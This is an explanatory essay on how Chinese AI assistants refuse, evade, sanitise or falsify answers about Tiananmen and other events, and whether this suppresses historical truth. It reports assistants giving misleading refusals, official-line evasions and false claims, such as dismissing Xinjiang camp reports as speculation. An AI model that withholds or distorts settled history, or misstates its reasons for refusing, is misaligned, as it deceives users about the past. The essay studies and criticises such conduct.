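# State control of what AI assistants say about history, and whether it suppresses historical truth

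## The dispute, and how an assistant comes to withhold an answer

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, that answers questions in ordinary language. Many people now use one instead of an encyclopedia or a search engine, including for questions about history. Some assistants refuse to discuss events that a government wants forgotten, or give that government's version of them. The best-documented cases come from China, where the law requires AI companies to keep political content within official limits. Critics say this suppresses historical truth. People disagree about whether it does, when it is wrong, and who is responsible.

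The most familiar case dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek, the free assistant of a Chinese start-up of the same name, had just become the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. A Reddit user asked it which famous picture has a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app began to answer, identifying the photograph as "Tank Man" or "The Unknown Rebel" and dating it to 5 June 1989. It had got as far as the word "Tiananmen" when the text disappeared and a message replaced it: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

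PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* reports that the site repeated the test and was also refused an answer. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre, Then Gets Caught* describes a screen recording in which the answer vanishes. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reports seeing the app erase its answers to questions about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square and about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

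The photograph shows a man blocking a column of tanks in Beijing. Nobody has established who he was or what became of him. In the spring of 1989, students and other citizens occupied Tiananmen Square, in the centre of the city, and protests spread to some 400 other places in China. The protesters' demands included an end to corruption, a free press and democratic reform. On the night of 3 to 4 June, the army advanced on the square with tanks and assault rifles and fired on people who stood in its way. The government counted 241 dead, while Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) gives the death toll as "hundreds, perhaps thousands".

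DeepSeek's app was not unusual among Chinese assistants. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. Among the other Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and ChatGLM only 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time.

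### Four places where an answer can change

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that a developer trains on large amounts of text to produce text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The model consists entirely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Whatever it can produce about Tiananmen in 1989 is spread across those weights and mixed in with everything else, so it contains no article on the subject that a censor could find and delete.

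That makes control awkward, and it explains why companies (and the states that regulate them) have several points at which to intervene.

The earliest influence is the pretraining text, the mass of web pages, books and news from which the model learns to predict the next token. If censors have already removed an event from much of that text, the model has less to learn from, and if official accounts of the event are plentiful, the model is more likely to repeat their wording. Pan and Xu point out that decades of digital censorship have left some subjects, including protest, largely absent from the Chinese text that developers train on. The user sees nothing unusual, because the answer is fluent and looks complete even when it is thin or phrased as an official would phrase it. The effect can also reach models built in other countries without anyone planning it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part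 case study on China’s media’*, reported a finding that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further on how to answer and what to decline, a stage called post-training. Typically, the developer first shows the model examples of instructions followed well, then rewards preferred kinds of answers. This training teaches a model to refuse requests for a bomb recipe, and it can do the same for questions about a famine. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek sometimes responded to the question "What happened during the great leap forward?" by saying that it could not answer and was designed to be "helpful and harmless". (The Great Leap Forward was Mao's economic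 campaign of 1958 to 1962, which ended in mass starvation.) Such a refusal appears as a complete reply in the assistant's usual polite tone and stays on the screen.

Post-training can also produce answers that don't look like refusals. When Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's assistant Qwen why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post, one of its five answers denied that he had been dismissed and called the change a "normal cadre rotation". The other four reported the dismissal. The trained-in refusals were just as erratic, appearing on average in only three of five tries, which is too few for a company whose regulator expects the forbidden answer never to appear.

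A company can also steer an assistant with standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, and can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model. The company places these instructions, written in plain text, before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and the model reads them together with the question. They may set the assistant's name and tone, and they may also tell the model to avoid a subject or follow a certain line on it. The user sees an ordinary answer or a polite change of subject, and can't easily tell whether it results from the system prompt or from post-training.

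The filters come last. They are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Ablove and colleagues made the most detailed study of them. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services. They asked each question in English and in both forms of written Chinese, and ran the full set five times. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and the data that the company's server sent to the browser, and detected the filters from differences between the two.

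All five services blocked some questions before the model produced a word. Four of them always blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June that Chinese internet users invented to get past censors, in both forms of Chinese. The user gets only a stock message. Three services also withheld the answer after running a web search and sending the links to the user's computer.

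A filter can also check the answer itself, while the model is writing it or once it is finished. Assistants send their text piece by piece, so the user may have read a paragraph by the time the filter detects a forbidden name. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, and the server sent the whole answer, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content. The same thing happened with the Tank Man answer. These filters are also inconsistent, because they react to whatever the model happens to write. In 349 cases, a filter caught the answer at least once in five tries, but it caught all five in fewer than a tenth of those cases.

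The amount of filtering varies widely between companies. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, while DeepSeek's blocked 88 and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. A service with few filters may instead rely on trained-in refusals, and Doubao had some of those too, so these counts are not a reliable ranking of candour. But all five companies work under the same national rules, so the spread suggests they have some discretion in applying them. The researchers saw no difference in the filters when they ran the tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

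The person asking cannot easily tell these layers apart. DeepSeek's interface showed no warning that distinguished a blocked question from a blocked answer or a trained-in refusal, so Ablove and colleagues had to inspect the network traffic to identify which had occurred. Outsiders also have trouble tracking refusals at scale. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it.

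### Why a downloaded copy may answer differently

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their models' weights, so anyone with the right hardware can run these open-weight models without using the developer's own app. According to Liu and colleagues, a downloaded copy keeps any restrictions that pretraining and post-training built into the weights, but it does not include the filters and standing instructions in the developer's service.

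The early tests seem to conflict on how much that is. Meyer ran a DeepSeek model on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre but refused to answer when asked whether Xi had done any bad things. It did answer the same question about Donald Trump. Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right About Chinese AI Models* reports that two locally run models freely answered questions about politically significant events in China in 1989. But *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous, still refuses when people run it privately.

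Most of the conflict goes away once one looks at which model each of them had. R1 itself is far too big for a laptop. Meyer's copy was a distilled version, meaning a small model of another make (Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama) to which DeepSeek had transferred some of R1's abilities. Interconnected used DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 2.5, which are different models again. Only Naseh and colleagues were testing R1. They gathered about 10,000 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly and that three Western models did not flag as harmful. In 97% of them R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it openly refused. (These figures describe the form that R1's censorship takes. They cannot show how often it occurs, because the researchers kept only the prompts that set it off.)

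In one example, they asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. Its refusal matches, word for word, the one that Ablove and colleagues collected from DeepSeek's hosted app, which was running a different DeepSeek model. This copy of R1 was private, so a filter in the company's service can't have produced the refusal, and it must come from the weights.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning with the answer for 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords. Reasoning often runs longer than the answer, which may account for part of the gap. The comparison also can't cover the cases that Naseh and colleagues classed as censored, because R1 skipped the reasoning in them. Even so, a term that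 appears in the reasoning but not in the answer was available to the model.

All of this continued after R1. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026 and is also free to download and modify, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* described Alibaba's Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Qwen has been downloaded more than three billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber. Modified copies do not always keep the restrictions. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a model derived from one of DeepSeek's did not keep them.

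### The argument against such refusals

The complaint that people make about the Tank Man case is usually a single word, censorship. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The assistant withholds or distorts a true account that it could give.
2. It does so because of a state.
3. As a result, people are less able to learn what happened.
4. No legitimate aim justifies this.
5. The developer could act otherwise.

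Therefore the state and the developer do wrong, and they share the responsibility for it.

The conclusion depends on all five. If no state had contributed to the refusal, the complaint would be about a company's editorial judgement or poor engineering. If the developer had no choice, only the state would be to blame. A refusal that deprived nobody of knowledge might still be objectionable, but it would be odd to say it had suppressed the truth.

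Each premise is disputed. An engineer who attributes bad answers to gaps in the training text, or to the errors that all language models make, will deny that the assistant could have given the true account. A market analyst who thinks that Chinese firms build for Chinese customers and with fewer resources will dispute the role of the state. Pan and Xu judge that such factors cannot explain the whole difference, but warn that their own study does not establish a cause. Someone who knows that the Tank Man photograph is one search away, at least outside China, will doubt that anybody has lost the means to learn about it. A defender of state sovereignty holds that a government may restrict what people say about the past to protect public order or national unity, and so rejects the claim that the restriction has no legitimate aim. The compliance officer of a Chinese AI company, whose regulator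 can shut the service down, will say that the developer could not have acted otherwise.

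## Refusing, evading, leaving out and lying

The first premise, that an assistant withholds or distorts a true account it could give, covers at least four behaviours. An assistant can openly refuse the request, evade it by replying about something else, sanitise the event by mentioning it but removing or softening its damning facts, or state a falsehood. People who complain about censorship tend not to distinguish these behaviours, although they leave the user in quite different positions.

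In 2025, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. Its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, found that they refused, evaded, left things out and lied. The group set its accounts to New York and wrote in Chinese, but using English, French or Japanese made almost no difference. All three chatbots refused to say anything about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. When the group asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates, the app began naming scientists, got as far as "Liu" and erased the whole list, much as it had done with Tank Man.

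The evasive replies were longer. Zhang Zhan is a Chinese journalist whom courts have repeatedly imprisoned for her reporting on the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan and on human rights. When the group asked DeepSeek twice why she was in prison, it gave nearly identical replies about China's independent judiciary and the dangers of disinformation, and neither named her. In July 2025 news broke that hundreds of Chinese children had lead poisoning from food containing industrial pigments. Asked about the scandal, DeepSeek replied that the government put people's lives and health first and was investigating. It gave similar replies to follow-up questions about who was responsible.

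Qwen called the camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang "education and vocational training centres", which is the Chinese government's term. This is sanitisation, because the answer confirms that the places exist but omits why anyone would object to them. Qwen also falsely dismissed reports of concentration camps as "baseless speculation", so an assistant can both sanitise a subject and state falsehoods about it. Ernie attributed such reports to hostile forces.

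Reporters Without Borders is a campaigning organisation (one of its questions to the chatbots was about China's place in its own press freedom ranking), and it gives no counts. Its examples are good evidence of what these chatbots do, but not of how often they do it.

Besides refusals, Pan and Xu counted "completely inaccurate" answers, meaning answers that lacked the key facts of a correct one. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American models' range of 6 to 10%.

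Some of these answers are hard to classify. When asked about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known Chinese democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information in China" indicating that he was one. That may be literally true, since the government doesn't want to describe him that way, but most readers will take it to mean that he isn't an activist. It seems better to classify an answer by what an ordinary reader would believe after reading it than by whether each sentence is literally true.

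### Ignorance and dangerous requests

Another Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo to Pan and Xu as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. The model may have had no accurate information to withhold, even though its answer looks like the most brazen lie of these examples. Language models invent plausible details when their training text contains little about a subject, which developers call hallucination. Pan and Xu note that a completely inaccurate answer can come from hallucination as well as from filtering. If Chinese censors had removed nearly every mention of Liu from the model's training text, it might have produced a guess about who he was.

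In one round of tests, China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, found that some chatbots refused to answer questions and others lacked the information to answer them. DeepSeek and another Chinese model, GLM-4.5, refused to discuss the 2023 trial of the journalists Huang Xueqin and Wang Jianbing for "subverting state power", while Ernie and ByteDance's Doubao answered in detail. The testers also asked about a driver who deliberately drove into a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang province. Most of the chatbots had no information about it, but Kimi-K2 gave a full account and drew on articles that had since disappeared from the Chinese app WeChat.

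The refusals about the trial are clearly withholding, but the blank answers about the school are not. Censorship of the training text may well have caused those blank answers. If so, the people who deleted the articles did the wrong earlier.

Declining a dangerous request is also different from withholding history. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, treat censorship as the subset of refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, often because of outside rules or pressure. Other refusals protect people from harm or reflect the limits of what a model knows. All of them may have the same apologetic tone, so readers can't tell them apart by the wording.

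What the assistant withholds is a better guide. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. An assistant that explains who did it, why, and how many people died, but won't explain how to make sarin, has withheld only a method. If it refuses to discuss the attack at all, it has withheld history, even if an overcautious safety team, not a government, caused the refusal.

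If a government argues that talk of a massacre is dangerous because it could bring crowds onto the streets, it is giving a reason to withhold the account, and so concedes that the assistant has withheld something. The government may be right about the danger.

### A working test

A reasonable test for withholding is whether the model has the account and answers comparable questions about other countries. The first condition rules out ignorance as the reason for the missing answer, and the second rules out a general rule against violent or dangerous subjects.

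The easiest way to check whether a model has learned an account of an event is to ask more than once. Qwen reported Qin Gang's dismissal in four answers out of five, so its denial in the fifth can't be due to missing information. An answer that a filter erases halfway through is even clearer evidence, since the model had already started writing it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models that developers have trained to censor can hold facts that they deny.

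The comparison question should closely match the sensitive one but embarrass a different government. For example, South Korean troops killed pro-democracy protesters in the city of Gwangju in May 1980. If an assistant gives the death toll for Gwangju but changes the subject when asked about the 1989 killings in Beijing, a general reluctance to discuss massacres doesn't explain the difference. Yadav and colleagues show a similar case, in which a Qwen model refused a sensitive question set in China but answered one set in France.

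The same comparison can be made with requests unrelated to history. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, reports in *An Export We Don't Want* that models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Osmonbekov reports that one American model refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump.

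The comparison can miss things, though. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Bratislava think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 stopped discussing the country it was asked about and recited Chinese government positions in about one in three answers. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about one in four. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with a sentence about Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

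The topic of the question triggered this behavior, and the country it named made little difference. Taiwan was the exception, as the models gave the official line even when asked about its food. They answered questions about geography or cuisine elsewhere normally. On the ten most affected topics, the average rate across the four models rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

A model like this might pass the comparison by treating human rights in China and Estonia alike, yet tell the user nothing useful about either. Passing therefore doesn't rule out political control, although failing is a strong reason to suspect it. When an assistant passes, it helps to look at what it says instead of the facts. An answer about Estonia that is full of Beijing's diplomatic slogans can hardly be a safety measure.

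The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because CEIAS asked each question once per language, used an AI model to score the answers, and accessed the models through an intermediary service whose suppliers may have added their own instructions.

### What DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning and left out of its answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought often shows whether the model had the historical account. The comparison of R1's reasoning with its answers, mentioned earlier, comes from a larger audit that also tried to classify the ways the model avoided a subject.

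*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested R1 on 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, an organisation that preserves material censored in China. Each topic had at least one suppressed article attached to it. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's own service for programmers to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also chose 20 topics unrelated to China, to see how the model responded when there was no political reason to withhold information. These included the attacks of 11 September 2001, the riot at the US Capitol and internet censorship in Iran.

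R1 gave neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%), which the researchers call a hard refusal. For four of them the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned nothing.

With another 72 topics, about 11%, R1's reasoning dealt with the topic, but its answer was about something else and contained no keywords from the question. None of the 20 comparison topics produced either result.

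Evasions outnumbered refusals by six to one, so counting only the refusals would have made it seem that DeepSeek censored very little. Pan and Xu found a much higher refusal rate for DeepSeek, about 36%, but they used different questions, many of them about dissidents and protests. The evasive answers in the audit mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Historical topics were among the worst affected, along with politics and the legal system. R1 refused or evaded roughly a quarter of the historical topics, but that is only about five out of 19.

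Counting keywords is a crude method because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or name it and leave out everything that matters. The researchers therefore tried to work out what a full answer would have said. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, treated the text it produced as the expected answer, and looked for words in it that R1's real answer lacked. Among the 286 topics about particular events, "transparency" was missing from R1's answer 52 times, "fact" 58 times and "policy" 68 times. Among the 360 broader topics, "government" was missing 66 times. R1's real answers on the broader topics also more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

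This second comparison is weaker than it looks. The most frequent missing word was "comment" (the Chinese word also means "review"), followed closely by "dimension" and "objective", while "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the missing words for particular events. A model would be expected to use these words when assessing a draft, and V3 may have been doing partly that. "Innovation" is also weak evidence of propaganda, since the word is common in Chinese business reports. The missing "government" and "transparency" are harder to explain away, but the 72 answers that lost their subject are stronger evidence than this comparison.

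On the historical topics, R1's answers stayed close to what V3 wrote from R1's reasoning, even though R1 had avoided about a quarter of those topics. The researchers suspect that in these cases the information was already missing from the reasoning, because of either filtering or the training text. The reasoning can therefore help show that R1 left a fact out of its answer, but a fact missing from the reasoning may be one that the model never learned or one that training taught it to avoid.

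### How often models soften the past

Sanitisation is hard to count because doing so requires knowing what a full account would contain. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote the accounts in advance. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each event has one summary that follows mainstream scholarship and another, which they call revisionist, that follows the version promoted by a government or an ideological movement.

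The researchers then wrote 11 kinds of request for each event. Some were what a curious person might type, such as a plain question or a claim to check. Others asked for a piece of writing, such as a textbook chapter, museum label, commemorative speech or social media post. The requests were neutral, with no hint that the user preferred either version. Five language models answered them, and three others compared each answer with the two summaries. An answer counted as non-factual unless most judges placed it closer to the factual summary.

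The non-factual rate ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini, an American model, to 31.6% for Mistral-7B, a small French one. GPT-4.1-mini was at 11.5%, Qwen3-32B at 13.9%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at 21.4%.

The judges also graded how the non-factual answers went wrong. Only between 0.8 and 4.2% of them endorsed the false version outright. The main failure was sanitisation, which Ortu and colleagues illustrate with an answer that describes a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". It accounted for more than half of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers and nearly half of DeepSeek's. Grok-3-mini instead treated the two versions as equally valid in 45% of its non-factual answers.

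Chinese models aren't the only ones that soften history. Some of the softening comes from the format. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and speeches did worst, and fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters did best. An eighty-word museum label has little room for detail, and ceremonial speeches are rarely blunt. But even a short text can be direct, as in the five-word sentence "Soldiers killed several hundred protesters."

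Ignorance explains some of the rest. The models gave non-factual answers 38% of the time about Guinea, which had 50 events in the dataset, compared with 12% about Russia and the Soviet Union and 11% about Germany. Nobody thinks Guinea's government has pressured AI companies. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good sources in English may be the cause.

One of the study's examples shows that ignorance can look much like a cover-up. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals and contaminated the surrounding villages, and the Soviet authorities hid the disaster. A prompt asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident of that year, without naming it. The model invented a dam burst that swept away villages. The label omits Kyshtym, as a Soviet censor's would, but the model was probably guessing. The study didn't separately check whether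 a model had learned the true account, so its percentages include both withholding and plain error.

Ortu and colleagues ran a second set of prompts that pushed for the revisionist version, for example by asking the model to defend a country against false accusations. The non-factual rate jumped to between 80.7 and 96.9%. These are the most alarming numbers in the study, but they reflect a different fault. An assistant that writes a patriotic defence of the official story on request has done what it was told, whereas one that invents a dam when asked what happened at Kyshtym has failed the person who asked.

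The harm in that case falls mostly on other people, if the user publishes the text as fact. But a user can have a decent reason for such a request. A history teacher, for example, might want a sample of propaganda for a class to analyze. Correcting one of the two faults can also worsen the other, because a developer who trains a model to turn down revisionist requests adds refusals on the same subjects where people already complain of too many.

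The study has clear limits. The three judges agreed on the basic verdict about 78% of the time and on the exact grade only 59% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, one judge found 8% of the answers non-factual and another found 28%. The judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time, which is reassuring, but that comparison covered only 30 answers. No professional historian helped choose the events or write the summaries, and most of the source material was in English or from Western scholarship.

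The five models are also medium-sized and well behind the best models of 2026, so newer assistants may do better. The judges agreed only loosely on grades, so the finding that models seldom endorse the false version outright is probably more reliable than the exact share of answers counted as sanitised.

### Two librarians

Suppose a government forbids libraries to lend a history book because one chapter describes a massacre. One librarian tells a reader who asks for it that the library owns the book but isn't allowed to lend it. In another town, a librarian gives a different reader a copy with that chapter removed and the pages renumbered to hide the gap, without saying that anything is missing.

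The reader who leaves without the book has learned nothing about the massacre, but she knows that the book exists and that the government objects to it, so she can look for it elsewhere. The reader with the cut copy has 300 pages and will probably learn far more about the period. But he will also wrongly believe that a serious historian of those years found no massacre to report, which gives him a reason to doubt a friend who later tells him about the killings.

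That is the best argument that open refusal is the lesser wrong. Both librarians enforce the ban, but only one deceives the reader, who can remain deceived after leaving the library. By this standard, DeepSeek did better than its rivals in the Reporters Without Borders test. It refused most often but did so clearly and directly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about R1, that an assistant that always appears to respond may leave people thinking they have had a complete and impartial answer.

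Real refusals seldom resemble the honest librarian's. A user who is told "Let's talk about something else" doesn't learn that there is a book or a ban. Users who already know about Tank Man can work out what was withheld, but they didn't need the answer. Someone who has only seen the photograph and wondered about it learns nothing and may assume the refusal was a glitch.

Pan and Xu describe an even more puzzling case, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao, a connection few tourists would guess.

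A refusal is open about withholding an answer, but it can still mislead people about the reason. When Reporters Without Borders asked about China's place in its press freedom ranking, which was 178th out of 180 in 2025, DeepSeek apologised that it had not been trained to answer the question. That makes a political restriction sound like a gap in training. The refusal to explain the Great Leap Forward, on the ground that the assistant was designed to be "helpful and harmless", in effect puts a question about a famine in the same category as a request for bomb-making instructions. A model's account of its own reasons is also unreliable.

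A softened account of June 1989 that leaves out facts still gives the user a date and a place to look up, which a stock refusal does not. That could make it more useful than a refusal to a suspicious reader, but it is clearly worse for a pupil who copies it into an essay and never thinks about it again.

How much the user gets is separate from whether the user can tell what is missing. A third librarian could hand over the cut copy with a slip naming the missing chapter and the law behind its removal, which would be better than what either of the others did. An assistant could likewise say in one sentence what it has left out and which law is the reason.

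Open refusal is the lesser wrong when the assistant admits that there is an answer and that a rule prevents it from giving it. DeepSeek's stock message is much less frank than that. It still does less damage than a false account, because it doesn't create a false belief about the event, and a puzzled user may ask elsewhere. A government that wants an event forgotten has reason to dislike the franker wording, because anyone who reads that the law forbids discussion of June 1989 learns that something happened then.

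## What historical truth is, and whether a state may settle it

Anyone who accuses an assistant of suppressing historical truth assumes that there are truths about the past and that people can recognise them. A defender of the assistant's refusals can question both assumptions, arguing that history consists of competing interpretations and that an assistant suppresses nothing by declining to take a side.

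The best-known reply to this kind of doubt is *Truth and Politics* (1967), by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. Arendt had fled Nazi Germany, and she wrote the essay after a bitter controversy over her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann. She believed that people had lied during the controversy about the facts she reported. The essay is about factual truth, by which she means plain statements about what happened. She contrasts it with mathematical truth and with opinion.

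If every geometry book were burned, people could probably work out the angles of a triangle again, but they could learn only from witnesses and records that Leon Trotsky had played a part in the Russian Revolution, which Soviet history books left out. A government that gets rid of both the witnesses and the records can therefore erase knowledge of such a fact, possibly for good. Arendt thought an important fact that had been "lied away" was very unlikely to be rediscovered.

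A political opinion improves as the person forming it considers more points of view, and people can compromise over it, but a fact stays the same however many people accept it. Facts aren't self-evident either, because witnesses make mistakes, people forge documents, and almost any event could have gone differently. This makes it fairly easy to pass off an unwelcome fact as an opinion, and Arendt counted blurring the two as a form of lying. She also noticed that people can treat a publicly known fact as if it were a secret. That describes June 1989 in Beijing quite well, since thousands of residents saw what happened and foreign television crews filmed some of it.

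### Five kinds of statement about June 1989

Arendt's distinction needs some refining before anyone can use it on an assistant's answers, because "what happened in 1989" covers several questions: whether an event happened, how large it was, what caused it, what to call it, and how to judge it. Evidence can settle some of these much better than others.

It is settled that soldiers shot civilians in Beijing on the night of 3 to 4 June. Residents, doctors, diplomats and journalists saw it, and the Chinese government published a death toll even though it had reason to play the killings down. In 2019 China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, implicitly acknowledged the crackdown when he told a conference in Singapore that stopping the "political turbulence" had been the correct policy.

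Most of the killing happened on the avenues leading to Tiananmen Square, especially to the west, though people often place it in the square itself. The last students left the square after negotiating with the troops, and witnesses disagree about whether anyone died there. Someone who says that nobody died in the square may be right and still give a badly misleading account of the night.

The number of dead is uncertain, but within limits. The official count of 241 includes soldiers. The Tiananmen Mothers, a group of bereaved families, have collected the names of 202 victims despite police surveillance, so their list is a minimum. Nicholas Kristof, then a *New York Times* correspondent in Beijing, estimated a few weeks later that 400 to 800 civilians had died. Early reports attributed a figure of 2,600 to the Chinese Red Cross, which then denied giving it. The British ambassador, Alan Donald,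 cabled London that at least 10,000 civilians were dead. His source was passing on what a member of China's State Council had said. Donald later lowered his estimate to between 2,700 and 3,400.

A list of names is much better evidence than second-hand talk in the first days of a crisis, and the ambassador's own revision is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10,000. It seems safe to say that more than 200 people died and that the true number was probably at least several hundred. Nobody outside the Chinese state can be much more precise, because the state keeps its records closed. The government is therefore partly responsible for the uncertainty, and it would be odd for it to cite that uncertainty as a reason for silence.

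Historians agree that the 1989 Tiananmen protests began after Hu Yaobang, a reformist former party leader, died that April, and that inflation and corruption contributed to them. They also agree that the leadership split, and that the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law and lost his post. They are much less certain who gave the order to fire and whether the leaders expected killing on that scale. *The Tiananmen Papers*, a 2001 collection presented as leaked records of the leaders' discussions, would answer some of these questions if it were reliable, but scholars disagree about how far to trust it.

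The name is harder to settle. Chinese officials first called the events a "counter-revolutionary rebellion" and later "political turbulence", while most people abroad call them a "massacre". Each name combines a factual claim with a judgment. "Massacre" usually means the killing of many people who can't defend themselves, which fits most of the evidence, although crowds also burned army vehicles and killed some soldiers. "Rebellion" implies an attempt to overthrow the government by force, which fits much less well. So the facts can rule out some names and still leave more than one possible.

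Whether the crackdown was justified is a moral question. Its defenders say that it gave China the stability it needed for decades of growth. Its critics answer that no amount of growth excuses shooting unarmed people. Historical records can inform that argument but cannot settle it.

An assistant that answered the first four questions but declined to rule on the fifth would withhold very little. DeepSeek gives a stock message in place of all five answers, including the one that even the Chinese government has given.

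### The argument from contestability

The case for treating a refusal as modesty has three premises:

1. All history is interpretation.
2. An assistant has no neutral standpoint from which to choose between interpretations.
3. Without such a standpoint, the modest thing is to decline to answer.

Much of the first premise is true, and Arendt accepted most of it. Historians choose a few events from an enormous number and fit them into a story, and their principles for choosing are not facts. She replied with an anecdote about Georges Clemenceau, France's prime minister at the end of the First World War. In the 1920s, a German representative asked him what future historians would say about who was to blame for the war. Clemenceau said he didn't know, but added, "I know for certain that they will not say Belgium invaded Germany." Arendt concluded that each generation may rearrange the facts from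 its own perspective but has no right to change them.

For June 1989, the premise is true of the moral judgement and largely true of the causes and the name. It has little to do with the death toll, which is uncertain because records are missing, and it hardly applies to the shooting itself. A sceptic could reply that even "soldiers fired on civilians" is a selection, since a Chinese official might begin with the burning vehicles. That would be an interpretive choice, but it would not refute the statement about the shooting, since both can be true.

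The second premise is plausible too. A model learns from unbalanced text, and it may answer differently in Chinese and in English. But an assistant doesn't need a neutral standpoint to report the official count beside the families' list of names. An assistant that discusses the Gwangju killings but not the Beijing ones also can't claim to be neutral. If doubt about interpretation were the real reason for its silence, it would have to avoid discussing the French Revolution as well.

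The third premise is the weakest. A modest witness says what she saw and how sure she is of it. An assistant can likewise say in a few sentences that troops killed at least 200 people and probably several hundred or more, that the figures conflict, and that the Chinese government has not opened its records. That answer is more modest than a refusal because the user learns which parts are uncertain and why, whereas a refusal makes the well-documented parts look as doubtful as the rest.

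Modesty can also go too far. In the HistoricalMisinfo tests, one model presented a factual account and a revisionist one as equally valid. Where the facts are settled, this blurs fact and opinion, which Arendt objected to.

It remains difficult to say who decides that a fact is settled. A sensible rule of thumb is to look for agreement among independent sources with opposing interests, and above all for admissions by the party that would most like to deny the event. Historians who follow that rule can still be wrong, and they correct one another by publishing better evidence, but some states have instead written the answer into law.

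### Holocaust denial and the Gayssot Act

Several democracies have memory laws, which prescribe or forbid statements about past events. This poses a difficulty for anyone who objects to state control of history only in authoritarian states. In 1990, for example, France passed the Gayssot Act, which makes it illegal to contest the crimes against humanity for which the Allies tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

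Robert Faurisson, a former professor of literature, attacked the law in a magazine interview a few months later. He called the gas chambers a "myth" and a dishonest fabrication. French courts convicted him and the magazine's editor, and he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee ruled against him in *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996).

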